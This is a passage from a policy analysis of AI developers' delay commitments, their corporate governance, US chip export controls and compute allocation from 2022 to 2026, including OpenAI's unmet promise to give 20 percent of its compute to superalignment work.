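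The public announcement is the best protection in the clause, because a company would have to admit that it was lowering its standards and say why. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it for its own rules on the most serious risks.

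### Anthropic's rule for being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a stricter promise. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one needed. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the protections were not ready. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

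Even these versions allowed exceptions. The first permitted looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI adopted a similar rule six months later.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises that Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, contrasts the new policy with the original commitment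 to pause.

The new version does tie delay to being in the lead, but not only to that. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current one on 2 December. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers what happens when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The commitments work out as follows:

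| Anthropic's position | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, with strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | Yes, until its own protections are as good |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No |
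| Competitors are close and the evidence about their safety is unclear | No |

Another clause commits Anthropic to try seriously to copy a rival's better safety measure if it can do so at a similar cost, but does not necessarily commit it to a delay. Since April, the policy has also made clear that the company may pause in other circumstances. Anthropic is therefore free to pause in the situations covered by the last two rows, but those are the situations in which competition makes pausing hardest.

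The clause about being in the lead closely resembles the argument that a lead buys time for safety. Anthropic would use its lead to take precautions, then continue development once the lead was nearly gone. If it were three months ahead and considered a one-month lead insignificant, it would have to wait at most two months. Under the 2023 promise, a pause would have continued even after a rival overtook it.

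The clause also requires "clear evidence" about competitors, which is hard to get when companies hide their best models. In August 2022 Anthropic was holding back Claude, and OpenAI had just finished GPT-4, which it would not announce for another seven months. A company in Anthropic's position could easily have thought it was ahead when it was not. I suspect that more often a company will have no duty to wait, because it cannot rule out a hidden rival.

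The first half of the test may soon apply. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that, based on what it expects from future models, it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing does not name those models or give a date, and that Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic has also admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened. A company could therefore use up much of a short lead before it realised that the rule applied. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, Amodei described the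 company's measures as voluntary.

### OpenAI's board and the events of November 2023

A rule about delay depends on the people who can enforce it. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete control in 2023. It could stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, and investors in the company's for-profit arm had no vote. Yet Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

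On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employee shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

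There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. A law firm's review, commissioned by the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. There was still a connection to the use of a lead, because Altman had criticised Toner for co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back Claude and linked ChatGPT's release to "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies.

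Whatever its reasons, OpenAI's board could not make its decision last, because staff could leave and Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers, could hire them. Staff and Microsoft would have had the same options if the board had tried to delay a valuable model for safety.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its investors' interests with a wider purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and the right to appoint the company's directors. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, when the whole company was worth more than $500 billion. The foundation therefore owns roughly a quarter of the shares.

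The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. One requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A safety committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, can halt a release. Most companies give no one outside management such strong formal power over a single release.

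The main weakness is that nearly the same people run the foundation and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who do not, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline. The other nine have to protect the mission as foundation directors and the investors' interests as company directors. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the statement no longer includes the word "safely". The wording matters less than the conditions, which the attorneys general can enforce.

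### Anthropic's trust, founders and investors

Anthropic's founders held back Claude before the company had any special body to protect its mission. The company announced such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, and they are meant to elect directors who will take the company's public purpose seriously. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could elect four of the seven directors in October 2026, but one of those four seats was empty. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

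Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how it divided the votes:

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, through one jointly held share |
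| Holders of ordinary shares | At most 49.9 percent of that vote |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Shares with no vote, except where the law requires one |

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. They lose these votes once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

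This structure gives Anthropic's leaders unusual freedom to accept lower profits. Outside shareholders cannot vote them out for delaying a model, but the same protection applies if they release one too early. Under the RSP, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves major development and release decisions. That officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust cannot directly order a delay. It can veto Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but if it disagrees with a release, its main remedy is to replace directors, which could take longer than the lead lasts. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how easily shareholders could change or dissolve the trust.

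Investors can also have influence without votes. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google put in about $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help buy it, bought about $1 billion of stock. The money could help Anthropic afford to delay a release. But Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers while the finished model earned nothing, and its employees, like OpenAI's in 2023, own shares whose value depends on what the company releases.

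## American chip policy, 2022–2026

The US government owns few of the world's AI chips, but it can decide who buys them. American companies design most of these chips, and the factories that make them rely on American tools and software. The government can therefore require a licence even for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to Shanghai. Since 2022 it has used this power mainly to keep China behind. It has also tried to set security conditions for chip sales to other countries, and offered to let companies sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

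### A lead without an upper limit

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called for the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The country had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in important technologies. Sullivan also argued that the recent technology restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could not only prevent harm but also penalize an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

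The new aim of having the largest possible lead made it harder to use the lead for anything else, because selling older chips or slowing down would reduce it. A government that aims to stay two generations ahead can do either once its lead is larger than that.

### What the rules restrict

The first rule followed on 7 October 2022. Earlier American controls had targeted particular buyers, such as the Chinese supercomputer centres that lost access to Intel chips in 2015, but this one applied to all of China. It required licences for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and many of the machines and parts that Chinese factories would need to make their own. It also covered foreign-made chips that depended on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation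 and human rights abuses as its reasons.

American export rules score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same score as the H100 but slower connections, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that made it famous. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 that would have required a licence.

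| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule limits sales to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government withdraws the Diffusion rule | Looser |
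| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on computing that Chinese firms rent abroad | Tighter |

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the early tightening as "too little, too late", because officials took months to act on warnings. Chinese firms used the time to stock up, buying more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the memory controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

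### Chips in exchange for security

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, tried to use the American lead in AI chips to set a standard for other countries. Close allies could buy chips freely, China could buy almost none, and most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, each faced a cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at a combined performance score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 each. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia alone now has more computing power than that.

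A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's chip cap, and companies whose data centres met American requirements for preventing theft and diversion could apply for larger allowances. The rule also controlled exports of the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that dictated where countries could put chips and how they had to secure them.

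President Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It thought the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly governments by giving them second-class status. Anthropic had opposed even a delay, arguing that China would use the time to smuggle chips through third countries.

With the same announcement, the American government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world without permission would break its export rules, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend*.

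One argument against the caps was that countries short of Nvidia chips would buy from Huawei. But in September 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The US government probably had more bargaining power in 2025 than it thought. Nobody can say whether the caps would have improved security, because it never enforced them.

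### The Gulf deals

In the week it dropped the general rule, the administration began making individual deals. Trump visited the Gulf and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. The United Arab Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

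In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That is at least 87,500 H100-equivalents per company, counting each chip as 2.5 H100s. Each company's authorisation therefore exceeded the basic three-year cap that the Diffusion rule would have set for its whole country.

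In these deals, the United States still exchanged chips for security, but it also asked for investment and negotiated terms separately with each country. Private deals let Washington respond to each buyer's circumstances, but unlike a published rule, they don't give other governments a common standard for what they must do to qualify. Think tanks have continued to propose a broader arrangement. CNAS (2025), which specializes in national security, recommended combining stricter enforcement with partnerships to draw undecided countries towards the United States.

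### A safety institute on $10 million

The government also had a body that could have set standards for the models themselves. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the national standards laboratory. The institute developed tests for dangerous capabilities, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It could neither require a company to take part nor stop a release.

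Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain had started its own with £100 million. The CHIPS Act, which Sullivan praised in his speech, provided $52 billion over several years for American chipmaking and research. Building factories costs far more than testing models, but $10 million was hardly enough to study frontier models on the scale at which companies built them.

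In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the voluntary tests but concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign models. CAISI ran the test in which DeepSeek's model complied with most malicious requests. Its tasks also included protecting American companies from foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. CAISI could still help American developers find dangers, but its new role tied it more closely to competition with China.

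### Selling the lead

The April 2025 licence requirement stopped H20 sales to China. In July the government reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's score, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government arranged to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

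*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the licences' other conditions. Sales to China could not delay American orders or exceed half of equivalent sales within the United States. Sellers had to identify the final users and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely.

Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI, and 15 percent of that would have been $2.7 billion in income. But China restricted H20 imports after Washington lifted the ban, and, according to the newsletter AI Central, Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales there.

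Chinese companies ordered H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. The weak demand was therefore mostly Beijing's decision. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

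The United States did not negotiate these sales from strength. Washington asked for money and magnets, and the H200 terms mainly protected American supply and prevented diversion. None of these conditions required China to limit its AI development or test its models. China's refusal also showed that the chips gave Washington little bargaining power, at least on those terms, over a government that wanted its companies to depend on Huawei.

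### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips located in other countries. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese companies, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of possible amounts, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

On 15 November 2026 the government moved to require licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that serve companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The new rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Malaysia has also been a smuggling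 route. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes the export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one.

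ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about a million of them rented. If the rule ended all of this renting and others used the capacity instead, the rest of the world would go from having about 6 times as much computing power as China to about 10 times. At recent growth rates, that would add roughly five to seven months to the compute lead. The real effect will probably be smaller and slower, because the government may grant some licences and the rule targets shipments of chips, many of which are already in place.

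### How far the controls have held China back

The best recent evidence on China's computing power comes from Huawei's Horinger data center. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together they have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The paper used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs, and calculated from the heat it could remove how much power the computers could use. It assumed that each building held the Huawei chips on sale about four months before it opened.

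Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even the highest estimate of Horinger's capacity is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Production is just as lopsided. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The export controls explain much of the gap. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC.

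The controls have also made computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers. The prices below come from Epoch AI, except those for smuggled chips, which come from an order described in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, outside China | $40,000 | 2.5 | $16,000 |
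| Nvidia H100, outside China | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (assumed price) | $20,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia H100, smuggled | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Nvidia H20, sold legally in China | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |

The table exaggerates the H20's disadvantage, because buyers were also paying for its fast memory, and the smuggled price includes the rest of the server. Still, the cheapest Chinese option costs two and a half times as much as Nvidia's B300 for the same amount of arithmetic.

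It is much harder to find an effect on AI models. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the rich democracies as dominant in chips but the two sides as equal in models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. By either assessment, four years of controls have not produced a gap in models nearly as large as the gap in chips.

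RAND's explanation is that controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. Money also matters, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China would probably have less computing power than the United States even without the controls, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much less.

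### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the United States gave Huawei a protected market by cutting China off. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and argues that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

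Epoch AI describes how the export controls could help Huawei in the long run. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers push it to its limits and expose its faults. If the controls force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the company will get the same kind of help and may learn earlier what future models need.

But Chinese laboratories have so far used domestic chips mostly for running models, which is easier than training them. DeepSeek has no plans to train on its new chips. It tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. This may be changing. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

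Huawei's growth also depends heavily on foreign parts. Its main 2025 chip contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Of the 1.5 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Controls on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so extra demand does little to raise its output. If Washington let Nvidia sell more chips to China now, China would have more computing power and Huawei would probably still sell everything it made. The critics' argument will become stronger around 2030 if Chinese factories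 overcome the memory shortage and Huawei has improved its software by then.

So the evidence supports the claim that the controls have delayed China in computing power. They have not stopped Chinese progress, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, predicts that they can at best slow it.

### What the time is for

Most people who say that export controls buy time want to use that time to compete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* calls for American companies to capture the global AI market while they are still ahead. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* recommends using the time to attract talent and build research facilities.

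Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for using some of the American lead in computing power to improve safety. Parrack puts that lead at nine to one and argues that the extra experiments and AI workers it allows would let the United States slow frontier development and still stay ahead. Parrack also considers the objection that chip controls might fail during the slowdown. In Parrack's view, effective controls make it safer for the country to slow down, but the government still has to decide to do so.

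Officials have not made that choice in their public statements. Sullivan's four priorities were investment in science, talent, protection of American technology, and alliances. He did not mention using the lead to make AI safer. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up Biden's China policy as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to avoid conflict. The November 2026 announcement refers to national security and to spreading American technology around the world.

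Two broader policy documents include safety work. Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 directed the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Both also aimed to keep the United States ahead, but neither reserved any part of that lead for safety or named a danger that would justify slowing down. American developers can buy advanced chips without promising to test what they build with them, although the government has required companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to take security measures before they can buy the same chips.

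## Where AI computing power has gone, 2022–2026

American export rules determine who can buy advanced chips, but the buyers decide how to use them. The leading AI developers have used most of their computing power to run experiments and serve customers, and only a small part to train the models they release. None of them appears to publish the share it uses for safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to safety but, by several accounts, never delivered it.

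### Owners and users

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Many of their chips are never used for frontier models. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, whoever owns the chips. The last column below shows its December 2025 figures as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

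| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 4% |

The number of chips running worldwide is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. With the lower total, OpenAI's share would be nearer 15 percent. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity the company disclosed. The figure for Google DeepMind is less certain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't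 know how Google divides its chips.

The companies that could slow frontier AI down probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in 2025, but their share may grow quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers that start with 20 percent and expand a third faster than the world total would have about 80 percent within five years. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects this to happen sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If that is right, these two companies will decide how to use most of the American lead.

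A developer can also rent its computing power to a competitor. In 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year.

### Experiments, final training runs and users

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example of how a frontier developer divides its compute. Epoch AI estimated the split as follows:

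| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs for released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of that year are forecasts. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion for research, which together with training brought research and development to $5 billion.

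Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs, meaning the ones that produced the released versions. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent of a chip ($1.50 to $3). With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the cost is

60,000 × 120 × 24 × $2 ≈ $346 million.

The estimate is rough, since the lowest values for all three inputs give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

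For most other models, analysts know more about the amount of arithmetic than about the chips, so they use a different formula:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × hourly price.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30 percent of that rate and $2 an hour, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, would cost about $37 million.

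The pattern is similar at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that the two companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently due to failed jobs and waiting time.

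This helps to explain how followers keep up with less compute, since most of the leader's research spending goes on finding out what works, and followers can skip much of that. If this explanation is right, followers should spend a larger share on final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits the prediction, though its share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

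Serving users has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute, which Epoch AI found was split roughly evenly between users and research and development in 2025. The company's spending on research and development compute still rose that year, from $5 billion to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving users, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, so about 60 percent went to research and development. Patel expects the balance to shift back towards training as AI systems do more of the research.

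There is no comparable split for 2026, but the totals are much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The company has committed to at least $542 billion of future spending, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In the second quarter, it earned about two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute.

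These commitments make delaying a model more expensive. When chips are scarce, a company that moves some from serving customers to safety research also gives up income.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It made this commitment voluntarily while it was a leader in AI, with GPT-4 probably the best model available to the public.

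The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. That figure is a rough substitute for the unknown amount OpenAI had secured by July. Twenty percent of it is about 20,600 H100-equivalents, and 5 percent is about 5,150.

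| End of year | OpenAI's total compute | 20,600 as a share | 5,150 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still been giving the team only about 1 percent of its compute by the end of 2025. "Secured" might also include contracts for future computing power, which would make all these shares larger.

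The team didn't get even that much, according to about six people who spoke to Kahn. They said OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. The team had to get its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and the team received far less than 20 percent. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

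In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had held back more ambitious projects.

Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. Both may be true, since a team that has to compete for chips every quarter can run short even with an influential supporter.

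Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then closed the team, which had about 25 members left, and moved the team's work into the company's wider research. In reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

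Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. Leike's statement supports their account of a shortage, but not the exact share. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI broke the promise, but the 1 to 2 percent figure is not a precise measurement. OpenAI may also have used compute for safety work outside the team.

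OpenAI had promised a share of its chips without setting a schedule, saying how the amount would be calculated or letting anyone outside the company check it. The managers who had to supply the chips also had other uses for them. The failure had little to do with a rival overtaking OpenAI.

### What is known about safety budgets now

No leading developer appears to have published the share of its compute that went to safety in 2025 or 2026. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and none of the spending figures above separates safety from other research. Gan assumes a starting share of 5 percent in a model of the AI race.

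Outside safety ratings are a poor substitute for figures on how much computing power companies give their safety researchers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. It credits Anthropic's transparency, safety framework, technical research and governance, but a company could score well in these areas without giving safety researchers many chips. Counts of safety papers are also a poor substitute, because a paper that needed one chip counts as much as one that needed a thousand.

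Governments have given researchers some computing power, but far less than AI companies use. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the country's public AI computers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with about the arithmetic speed of an H100. Researchers from many fields share Isambard-AI, which has 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In July 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, a research fund that offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 380 H100s for a year.

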